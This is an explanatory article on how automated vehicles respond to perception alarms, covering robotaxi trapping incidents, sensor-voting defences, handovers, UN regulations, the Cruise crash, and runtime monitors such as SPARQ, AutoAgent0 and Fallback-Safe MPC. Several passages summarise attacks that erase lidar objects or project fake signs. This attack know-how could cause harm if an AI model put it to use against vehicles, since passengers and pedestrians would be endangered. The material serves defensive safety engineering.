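Some people now use the same behaviour to trap robotaxis. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo car with three passengers inside, punching its windows and threatening to kill them. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi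 Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* describes a similar attack in May, in which one man held the car's bumper and remote staff reportedly also declined to move the car.

Waymo calls the January attack rare. Another passenger, whose car was surrounded by five men on e-bikes, told Griffith he had felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked. But a passenger is still in danger if an attacker gets through the window.

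A man in Denver is accused of trapping or blocking Waymo cars and throwing eggs at them about 30 times since the company launched its service there in September 2026, often using traffic cones. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats a cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. A human driver could get out and move the cone.

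Waymo says cleaning costs $800 to $2,000 per car. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, the district attorney's office told The Denver Post that it did not believe a crime had been committed "because there was no damage". Stumpf wrote on 3 December in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still looking into the case. One person caused all 30 incidents with very cheap tools, though they are a tiny disruption overall because Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week.

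### What the defences cost

One defence is to compare sensors. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real hazards and raises a false alarm 1% of the time on an empty road, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the car brakes under three rules.

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | Real hazard | Empty road | False obstacle in one sensor | Real hazard hidden from one sensor |
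|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 99.8% | 2% | 100% | 95% |
| Both of two sensors | 90% | 0.01% | 1% | 0% |
| At least two of three sensors | 99% | 0.03% | 2% | 90% |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false stops, but the car then misses 10% of hazards even without an attack, and an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling either sensor. The car also has to wait for the slower sensor. A vote among three sensors resists both attacks that cause false stops and attacks that hide hazards, but it needs a third sensor. Cao and colleagues note that this defence works only while most of the sensors are working correctly. Fog or darkness can impair several at once.

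A network that combines two sensors, rather than taking a vote between them, can be fooled through just one. In the *ATLAS* tests, Zhang and colleagues included a detector that combines camera and lidar. Although they manipulated only the lidar data, the detector missed 68% to 100% of the erased vehicles. The test counts a vehicle as missed if the detector's box is too far off, so a car might still have braked for some of them. Even so, the intact camera images gave little protection.

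A system can also check whether an object is physically plausible. A real vehicle blocks the laser's view of whatever is behind it, but early false vehicles often did not. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this check to cut the success rate of false vehicles from about 80% to 5.5%. The check may work less well against newer attacks, since the false vehicles in *ATLAS* do block the view behind them.

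Nassi and colleagues built a check that detects projected images using only the camera. Four small networks assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. The researchers report a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. But if such a check ever misclassifies a real pedestrian as a projection, the car won't brake for that person.

Requiring a detection to persist across several frames filters out brief deceptions. At ten frames a second, a projected stop sign that lasts 125 milliseconds appears in at most two frames. A three-frame check would ignore it, but would not stop an attacker who keeps projecting the sign.

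Requiring several consecutive scans before braking makes the system more likely to miss hazards that appear suddenly. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* tested a brake that usually has this requirement. In simulations with objects crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in only 1.12% of harmless cases, but it braked in only 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing about 24%. A stricter check would also help an attacker who hides hazards, because every interruption restarts the count of consecutive scans.

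The car can also respond mildly at first, for example by slowing down while it checks the alarm. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second and then, if the alarm is confirmed, at 8 m/s². A false alarm that clears within the half second slows the car by less than 4 km/h. If the hazard is real, the car needs about 5 metres more to stop than with full braking from the start. If immediate full braking would have stopped the car just short of a pedestrian, the car would instead hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The mild response is therefore suitable only when the alarm comes early enough to leave room for the extra stopping distance.

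None of these checks helps when the obstacle is a real person who refuses to move. The Los Angeles Times article *After man tries to drive off in a Waymo* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars can manoeuvre evasively, honk and announce that they are calling 911. Waymo could also let remote staff drive a car away from an attacker, as a taxi driver would, but they would have to judge through cameras whether everyone nearby was clear of the wheels, and a mistake could kill someone. Waymo's refusal to allow this protects people outside the car but leaves its passengers at greater risk. That is reasonable when someone is only blocking the road, but much harder to defend when an attacker is breaking the windows and the car has a clear way out.

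## Which other responses are there, and how is one chosen?

Instead of making an emergency stop, an automated car can respond to an alarm by slowing down, stopping gently, pulling over to the shoulder, switching to a backup system, asking a remote operator for help or asking the person in the driver's seat to take over. Most of these responses disturb traffic less than an emergency stop, but they take longer and need more parts of the car to work.

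### Handing over to the driver

A handover needs a driver who is awake and able to drive. It also needs the automated system to keep driving until the driver is ready, which is a problem if the alarm means the system has become unreliable.

Takeover time is the time from the request until the driver steers, brakes or otherwise takes control. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take over without time pressure. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the drivers had been reading, but the slowest takeover took almost 26 seconds.

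If a car is travelling at 120 km/h on a dry road and a stationary obstacle blocks its lane, the latest useful alarm comes 2.6 seconds before impact, even when the car brakes by itself. An average driver alerted that late would still be reaching for the controls at impact. After taking over, drivers in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues still needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was stable again.

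UN Regulation 157 sets rules for handovers in cars that drive themselves on motorways but expect the driver to take over on request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or its automated system has a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

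The regulation treats an imminent collision separately. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, and may brake at full power or steer around the obstacle. The rules therefore roughly match the two kinds of alarm, with immediate hard braking for an obstacle and a slow handover for most other problems.

In the slow handover at 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres during the ten seconds before it brakes and another 139 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It stops 18 seconds and almost half a kilometre after the request. That is acceptable if the car is approaching the end of the motorway. But if its cameras have become unreliable, it may drive most of that distance without detecting what is ahead, so the designer has to decide which perception alarms count as severe failures.

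### Slowing down

Slowing down works when perception is impaired but still usable. Suppose fog or a dirty lens prevents a car from detecting obstacles more than 30 metres away. On a wet road, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to 54 km/h. A car travelling at 120 km/h could therefore slow to 54 km/h and keep driving.

However, the car can't reach that speed at once. Slowing down at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about six seconds and 150 metres, and until then the car is driving too fast for what it can detect. To choose the speed, it must also determine its new detection range. If a network misses a pedestrian at 10 metres because her posture is unfamiliar, no moderate speed makes the car safe for her, although a slower impact would injure her less.

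### Switching to a backup

A car can also keep driving by switching to a different sensor or a simpler planner. If this backup is already running, the switch can happen within a tenth of a second. Switching only helps if the backup doesn't share the fault.

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe a simple rule-based layer that checks whether each path from a learned planner is physically possible, obeys the traffic rules and stays clear of other road users' predicted movements. If a path fails, the layer generates alternatives that keep a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop, and selects the acceptable one closest to the original plan. They tested the layer in simulation and on a real car in San Francisco.

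In simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving, the layer reduced collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Abrupt braking also fell, from 313 to 24 events, so a fall-back that includes emergency stops can make the ride smoother if it also has other options. However, the car drove more hesitantly, and cases in which it fell well behind the human driver's recorded progress rose from 214 to 277 per 1,000 miles.

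The layer uses the same description of the surroundings as the planner it checks, so, like the Simplex designs, it protects against bad decisions but not against a pedestrian the perception system has missed. A second perception system could help, and the *AutoAgent0* results discussed below give some idea of how much.

### Three ways to stop

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, classifies minimal risk manoeuvres. It applies to light vehicles with automation from level 3, where a driver must take over on request, to level 5, where the car never needs a driver. The standard distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. It sets requirements and tests for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2).

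A straight stop needs little more than working brakes and wheels that point ahead. It suits a car that can no longer detect its lane or control its steering, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² ends up almost 10 metres from the path of its lane, which is more than two lane widths. At 8 m/s² it ends up only 2.4 metres away. Gentle braking is therefore not always safer, even when no obstacle is near.

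An in-lane stop avoids this drift, but the car must be able to steer and locate its lane. At 4 m/s², the stop takes 8.3 seconds from 120 km/h, or 3.5 seconds and 24 metres from 50 km/h. Gentle braking greatly reduces the danger of being hit from behind. In the earlier example, a driver following one second behind at 120 km/h hit a car that braked at 8 m/s². If the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the same driver, braking at up to 6 m/s² after one second, can keep at least 27 metres away. The main danger comes after the stop, when the car is standing in a traffic lane.

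A shoulder stop gets the car out of the lane, but the car has to know where the shoulder is, check that it is empty and detect vehicles approaching from behind and beside it. Suppose a car in the middle lane has slowed to 80 km/h, needs five seconds for each of two sideways moves and then brakes at 3 m/s². The manoeuvre takes about 17 seconds and 300 metres. If the alarm came from a failed side camera, the car may not be able to make the first move safely.

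ISO covers the shoulder stop (type 3) in a second part, which is still a committee draft. The final draft of the first part, as listed by ISO, has a clause on changing the type of manoeuvre. Conditions can change during a stop that lasts 17 seconds. For example, a car that finds a broken-down lorry on the shoulder could change to an in-lane stop. The standard doesn't cover how a car detects that it needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the designer decides which type of stop follows the monitor's alarm.

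The trucking company Kodiak keeps a planned stop ready at all times in its automated trucks. According to Duvallet's *Fallback*, each truck continuously checks more than 1,000 safety-critical components, and if one fails, it immediately switches to the planned stop instead of "blindly applying the brakes". Kodiak tests these stops by introducing faults in simulation and on a track, but Duvallet gives no success rate.

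### The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 covers only cars whose driver can take over. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle. The forum adopted a matching global technical regulation at the same time. New UN regulations take effect at the earliest six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

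The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) quotes a meeting report that lists what else they rely on: the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). A manufacturer will therefore mostly have to justify its choice of fall-back instead of just meeting a limit such as 4 m/s².

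UN guidelines from 2024, which informed the regulation, recommend that a vehicle bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue and no one is ready to take over, or when a handover fails. The regulation's final wording may differ, because negotiators amended the fall-back requirements in the last weeks before the vote. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework. That seems right for fall-backs in particular, since a safety case depends on the quality of the evidence about how well each type of stop works.

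### Asking a remote operator

A remote operator can usually answer a question or suggest a path while the car still controls its own movements. This requires a data connection, working cameras and an operator who is free to respond. Even a five-second wait is too long when there is an obstacle ahead, because a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time. A remote operator is more useful for helping to decide whether a stopped car may move again.

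The blackout in San Francisco showed how this response fails when hundreds of cars need help at once. Less obviously, it also fails when a car doesn't request help or doesn't wait for the answer. A crash there two years earlier shows both the value of a quick connection and the harm from not waiting.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath.

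Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) submitted both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out, to the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
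|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
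| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The taxi could have made its first stop earlier. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided the woman if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it started half a second later. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. Koopman places more weight on the earlier warning signs. The taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but its software didn't account for a possible collision between them.

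The second movement is a clearer failure. After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop and stay there or stop in the outermost lane. It wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the taxi's side and chose the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software moved the taxi further. The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

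To make a plain stop, the taxi would only have had to keep its brakes on. To pull over safely, it needed to know where it had hit the woman, where she was now and which lane it was in, and it was wrong about all three. Its sensors were also poorly placed to locate her, because the taxi's body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never identified or tracked them.

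A much simpler signal stopped the taxi. Her body held back one of the wheels, and the difference between the wheel speeds put the taxi into a degraded mode that made it stop, although the software still hadn't recognised that anyone was there. Without this, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a vehicle should at least wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. In the Cruise collision, remote staff connected within five seconds and saw video of the woman on the taxi's bonnet, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged this design. Pulling over is often right after a minor scrape between two cars on a fast road, but it is a poor default when the car may have hit a person, because blocking traffic for a few seconds does little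 harm compared with injuring that person further.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company's statement that, with the update, the taxi "would have remained stationary". The recall corrected the choice of response after such a collision but did not correct the perception errors that had made the original choice so dangerous. The agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

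### Choosing a response while driving

Under fixed rules such as Cruise's, the vehicle uses one of a few responses that designers prepared for particular events. Newer methods compare several possible paths when the alarm goes off. They can avoid unnecessary stops, but the comparison takes time and depends on the information the system has about the fault.

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network called SPARQ that estimates whether a perception error makes the car's plan unsafe. A separate monitor first estimates the position and velocity of an object that the perception system may have missed. SPARQ then rates the current plan as safe, risky or critical, assuming the object is there. If the plan isn't rated safe, SPARQ rates other plans and recommends a better one.

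The researchers trained SPARQ on recorded drives in Las Vegas with vehicles removed from the scenes. A slower program then scored each plan using ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first, staying on the road second and obeying traffic lights third. In one test scene, SPARQ recommended a lane change to avoid the removed car. In another, vehicles and a kerb left so little room that it recommended driving off the road, breaking the second rule to avoid a collision.

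SPARQ recognised 92% of the critical plans, and 72% of its critical ratings were correct. A more cautious method, which treats every place the missed car could reach as blocked, recognised 99%, but only 30% of its critical ratings were correct. In the two example scenes, the cautious method left a complete stop as the only acceptable plan. SPARQ thus avoids many needless stops, but it misses 8% of critical plans, compared with 1% for the cautious method.

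SPARQ is also fast. It rates about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds and proposes an alternative in another 0.006, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre in total. However, it needs the missed object's rough location from the monitor, so it can't use an alarm that only signals an unfamiliar image. It also assumes that the rest of the scene is correct. The test measured how well SPARQ rated plans in recorded scenes, so it doesn't show how many crashes a car would avoid by following its recommendations.

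A language model can interpret less specific alarms, but it is slower. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) divides the task into two stages. First, a small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the system compares with stored lists from normal operation. If the new list is too different, the system raises an alarm. A larger model then assesses whether the unusual scene is dangerous and selects one of several prepared fall-backs.

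For example, a drone that detects something unexpected might have to choose between two landing sites. While the larger model is running, the drone flies only where it can still reach both. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on drones and a simulated car. The fast first stage detected unusual scenes better than large GPT models that reasoned about each scene at length, so the slow model has to run only after an alarm.

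### Brake only if no better plan passes

*AutoAgent0* goes further by using a language model to choose the recovery manoeuvre. A rule-based verifier checks each path that the driving network proposes. If it rejects them all, the language model, which can interpret camera images, chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The program generates paths for the chosen manoeuvre and verifies them. If none passes, it returns the reasons to the model, which chooses another manoeuvre. The car brakes when the attempts run out.

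The researchers added these parts one at a time to a driving network called SparseDriveV2 and tested each version on unusual routes in the CARLA simulator.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With a verifier that brakes | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With additional perception checks | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 14.5 |
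| With perfect perception | 90.3% | 11.0 |

The verifier and its braking prevented most of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes. Adding the perception checks, which include comparing the camera with the lidar, reduced collisions further and let the car complete more routes. The checks added missed objects, so the car braked more often when it needed to, and removed false ones, which reduced unnecessary braking.

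Compared with braking, the recovery manoeuvres added about nine successful routes per 100 but also about nine or ten collisions. A stopped car avoids many collisions that a car manoeuvring around an obstacle can have. Having more options helps only if the system chooses well between them. When the program selected manoeuvres at random, it did worse than braking on both counts, with 73% successful routes and 21 collisions per 100.

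Braking first can also give the system time to correct a mistake. In one scene with a blocked lane, the model GPT-6 Astra misjudged the other vehicle's motion, but it braked and waited. It then detected that the vehicle was still there and passed it on the right. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B switched between creeping forward and swerving without correcting its interpretation of the scene, and its run ended with a collision and a timeout.

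The main weakness is the language model's delay, which the simulator removed by pausing while the model worked. A typical recovery request took 4.2 seconds, and a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its safety results don't cover this delay and that a real car would need a separate, fast safety control. The car would probably have to slow down or stop first, then use the model to decide how to continue.

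The researchers also compared the program with simpler monitors on 160 of the routes. The driving network alone succeeded on 63.8% of them. It succeeded on only 55.6% with a monitor that requests braking when distances are too short to be safe, and on 48.8% with an adapted version of Sinha and colleagues' method. The full program succeeded on 83.8%.

The comparison is probably unfair to the simpler monitors. A correction from one of them took effect only if it scored higher than the original path, and the score counts progress as well as safety. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the safe-distance monitor's correction was to brake, but the original path scored higher and the car crashed. A monitor with direct control of the brakes might have prevented the crash. The adapted method of Sinha and colleagues also had fewer manoeuvres to choose from than the full program. Its success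 rate rose to 61.3% when it was given the same ones.

### When the plan is safe but wrong

A collision-free path can still be unacceptable, for example because it leads into a closed road. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) therefore checks both whether a command is safe and whether it would let the car finish its task. It predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would come too close to another vehicle, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. The fall-back then follows the lane and reduces speed.

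They tested this in a simple motorway simulator with deliberately faulty commands. The car completed its task in 44% of 108 runs without a monitor and in 73% with the new monitor. It entered restricted areas in 31% of runs without the monitor and 15% with it. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety detected none of the faulty commands, and the success rate stayed at 44%.

The faults were of exactly the kinds that the monitor checks for, and the monitor had the location of every restricted area. Fire scenes, which robotaxis have repeatedly entered, aren't mapped in advance. The result is still relevant to choosing a fall-back, because emergency braking would have been the wrong response to these faults. The car wasn't about to hit anything and only needed a different command.

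### Which response fits which alarm?

An obstacle close ahead leaves time only for braking or, if the car has detected that the space beside it is free, for steering. Other alarms usually leave more time, but the response must not depend on the part that has just failed. The table applies these two considerations to common situations, assuming that the brakes work.

| Alarm | Situation | Response |
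|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the car's path | Only hard braking can prevent a collision or soften it | Emergency braking |
| Obstacle on the car's path | Enough distance for a gentle stop | Brake gently, or change lanes if the car can reliably detect the traffic beside and behind it |
| The planned path is unsafe | Perception is reliable | Switch to a verified alternative path, and brake if there is none |
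| One sensor has failed | Independent sensors still cover the same area | Continue on those sensors at a lower speed |
| Detection range has shrunk | The car knows the new range | Slow down until it can stop within that range, and ask the driver, if there is one, to take over |
| Perception is unreliable, with no backup | City street | Stop in the lane, then contact a remote operator |
| Perception is unreliable in front only | Motorway with a free shoulder, and the car can still follow its lane and detect traffic beside and behind it | Slow down and stop on the shoulder |
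| Perception is unreliable all round | Motorway | Stop gently in the lane with hazard lights on, or in a straight line if the car can't detect the lane |
| Perception is unreliable | On a level crossing | Clear the tracks slowly, then stop |
| The car may have hit a person | Any road | Stop and stay still until a person has checked around and under the car |
| The command is safe but breaks a rule of the task | No collision is near | Reject the command, slow down and plan again |

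## How can a system make sure that a safe stop is always possible?

Suppose an automated car follows a slow queue onto a level crossing and has to stop on the tracks, with cars close in front and behind. If its perception fails at that moment, it has no safe response, because a train may come and the other cars block its way out. A better monitor or stronger brakes wouldn't help. The mistake was driving onto the tracks before there was room for the car on the far side.

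Driving schools teach a rule against this mistake, and designers can apply the same idea to everything a system does. Throughout normal operation, the system must take only actions that leave it with a safe fallback it could still carry out if the alarm came next. The monitor for humanoid robots described earlier predicts whether a stop would succeed but doesn't change how the robot does its task, whereas other methods restrict normal operation itself.

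### What is a recovery set?

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, describe such a method for machines that need a neural network to perceive their surroundings. They assume that once the network fails, its output can be wrong by any amount, but some simpler sensors keep working. For example, a drone that no longer knows its position can still measure its tilt and speed, and an aircraft on the ground can still measure its wheel speed.

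A recovery set is a set of safe states in which the system can remain using only these simpler sensors. Let *x* be the system's state, *y* what the simpler sensors measure in that state, and *w* a disturbance such as wind. The function *f* gives the next state. A set *R* of safe states is a recovery set if there is a control rule π for which

*f*(*x*, π(*y*), *w*) is in *R*

for every state *x* in *R* and every disturbance *w* that can occur. Once the system is in *R*, it stays there, whatever the network's output.

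A drone sitting in a field with its motors off is in a recovery set because it needs no camera to stay there, but a hovering drone may not be, because it can drift without its camera.

The right recovery set depends on the task. In one simulation, a drone must land using its camera, so the ground is the main danger. The recovery set is the air more than 2 metres above the ground, and the fall-back is to abort the landing and climb away. A drone whose controller assumed that the camera would always work crashed when its vision failed after 1.5 seconds.

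### Two plans that begin with the same action

Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way to control vehicles and robots. At each time step, the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again using new measurements.

At each step, Fallback-Safe MPC makes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan. The fallback plan leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and uses only the simpler sensors. It must remain safe under every possible disturbance, and under every perception error up to a limit the designer chooses.

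The normal plan and the fall-back plan must begin with the same action. If the alarm comes one step after the controller takes that action, the system has already completed the first step of the fall-back plan and can continue with the second. If the plans began differently, the normal action might take the system to a place where the stored fall-back no longer works. The controller couldn't reliably compute a new one, because after the alarm it would no longer be able to determine the system's position.

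If no alarm comes, the controller needs a new pair of plans. For the fall-back, it can always reuse the old one by dropping the completed first step and adding one step of waiting in the recovery set. So if the system has a safe fall-back at the start, it has one at every later step. The proof requires the perception error to stay within the limit until the alarm, so the monitor must not miss a fault.

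### The drone that has to cross a road

In another simulation, a drone has to fly to a point on the far side of a road. If its camera fails, it must land, but not on the road. The recovery set therefore has two separate parts, the ground on each side of the road. At each step, the controller looks for a fall-back plan to land on each side and, of the options that work, chooses the one that best meets its control objective.

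Each plan covers 11 steps of 0.15 seconds, so the drone must always be able to land beside the road within 1.65 seconds. It can't do that if it crosses high up. According to the project page for *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the drone slows down and descends before it crosses. At first its fall-back is to land on the near side. Once it finds a safe plan for landing on the far side, it adopts that as its fall-back and flies across.

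For comparison, Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that flew normally and planned a fallback only after its camera had failed, and it came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor that raised the alarm as soon as the position error became too large, so the test shows the value of planning ahead but not whether a real monitor would react in time.

A car at a level crossing could follow the same rule. Like the Karlsruhe system for stopping after an electrical failure, it would at first plan to stop before the tracks and later beyond them. It may switch to the second plan only if the road on the far side is free. If a queue hides that road, the car can slow down to postpone the decision. At 50 km/h on a dry road, it must decide at least 19 metres before the tracks, but at 20 km/h it can wait until it is less than 5 metres away.

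### Setting the alarm threshold from past faults

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit missed faults. This statistical method calculates an error bound from past cases without assuming a particular data distribution.

They first record runs in the conditions where the system will operate, together with the system's true position. A fault occurs when the perception error exceeds the chosen limit. For each run with a fault, they keep a single number, the monitor's anomaly score at the moment the fault begins. This gives a list of *n* scores. During operation, the monitor counts how many scores on the list are higher than the current one. If that number is *k*, it calculates

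*q* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

and raises an alarm if *q* is no greater than 1 − δ, where δ is a setting that the designer chooses.

Suppose the list contains 49 faults and δ is 0.08. The monitor then raises an alarm when at most 45 of the 49 scores are higher than the current one, which means that the current score has reached the fourth-lowest on the list. If a new fault occurs under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in a ranking with the old ones. The monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest four places, which happens in 8% of cases. The general bound is

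P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(*n* + 1)

In the example, this gives 0.08 + 0.02, or 10%. The second term allows for rounding, because most values of δ don't correspond to a whole number of places.

The method also avoids the correlated frames that undermine persistence checks, because it uses only one score per run, and separate runs can be independent.

The bound holds even if the anomaly score is useless, but the monitor then raises far too many false alarms. If the score were unrelated to faults, the monitor in the example would still catch 92% of them, but only by raising an alarm in 92% of all frames. Conformal prediction therefore limits missed faults but not false alarms, which depend on how good the score is.

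It also needs many recorded faults to support a strict limit. To guarantee that the monitor misses at most 10% of faults, the designer needs at least 10 recorded faults, and for 1% at least 100. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by keeping the alarm on permanently. A limit of one in a million would require a million recorded faults, which is unrealistic for a car. The bound also holds only on average over the lists of faults that the designer might have recorded. With 49 faults and a δ of 0.08, about one list in 20 would give a threshold that misses more than 15% of faults.

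### When conditions change

The bound above assumes that faults during operation resemble the recorded ones. Without that assumption, it needs another term:

P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *D*

Here *D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability in calibration and its probability in operation. The events concern the system's state, its estimate and the anomaly score when a fault begins. If the designer calibrates the monitor in rain and the system then encounters snow, the scores may be distributed differently. With a *D* of 0.3, the bound in the example rises from 10% to 40%.

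Nobody can put a tight limit on *D* without further assumptions. *D* is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, plus a supervisor that has access to the true position and triggers the fall-back as soon as a fault begins. This supervisor also keeps the calibration runs safe.

The method can therefore handle a change that the designer expects. An aircraft trained on American runways could make calibration runs in Europe before it starts work there. However, the 10% would no longer apply if the runways later looked different from those in the calibration runs. Conditions on a single airfield may be stable enough for this, but a car driven across a continent will keep encountering new ones.

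### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxis along a runway at about 5 m/s (18 km/h) and must stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The researchers trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In 20 demonstration runs without a fall-back, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

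The fallback is to brake to a standstill. A fault occurs when the estimate is wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The monitor uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its anomaly score.

The aircraft has to allow for these errors even when its perception is working. Suppose it can brake at 2 m/s², an invented figure, and so needs about 6 metres to stop. If its heading is off by 7 degrees, it moves 0.8 metres sideways over that distance, and its estimated position may already be wrong by 1.3 metres. It must therefore always stay at least 2.1 metres inside the limit. A designer who tolerates larger errors will get fewer alarms, but the aircraft will have less room to move.

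The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. In about a third of them, darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise set in after 13 to 19 seconds and worsened over the next five. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting. With a tolerance of 5%, there were almost no false alarms. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed.

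The remaining stops, just under 20%, were unnecessary in the sense that the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. Many of them probably don't count as false alarms, because an alarm counts as false in the test only if the run contains no perception fault. The results also depend on how often the weather turned bad, since rarer faults would make a larger share of the stops unnecessary. About 600 of the test runs had no disturbance, so even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be one in 200 runs.

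The test counts any standstill within 6 metres of the centre line as safe. This criterion keeps the aircraft on the runway but doesn't account for other aircraft that may need to land there.

As of 2023, all the evidence came from simulation, and braking was the only fall-back in the taxiing test. The system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, because the statistical guarantee covers only the first fault in a run. An aircraft that stops in a brief shower would have to wait for someone to restart it. The 2024 method with a language model and two landing sites, which Sinha also worked on, extends the idea to several fall-backs.

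### Planning for everything other drivers may do

On a road, a planned stop can become unsafe even if the car's perception is perfect, for example if another driver cuts in. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed fail-safe motion planning for this problem. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a safety layer between the planner, which proposes a path, and the controller, which follows it.

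The planner bases its path on what other road users will most likely do. The safety layer instead calculates everywhere each of them could reach within the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules. For example, a car may brake, accelerate or change lanes, but not reverse along its lane. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the layer no longer applies that rule when calculating where that road user could go.

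The layer then keeps the first part of the proposed path and adds a fail-safe ending. This is a braking or swerving manoeuvre that avoids everywhere others could reach and brings the car to a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or a safe distance behind another vehicle. The car may follow the new path only if the layer has found such an ending. Otherwise, the car continues on the last path that passed the check, including its fail-safe ending.

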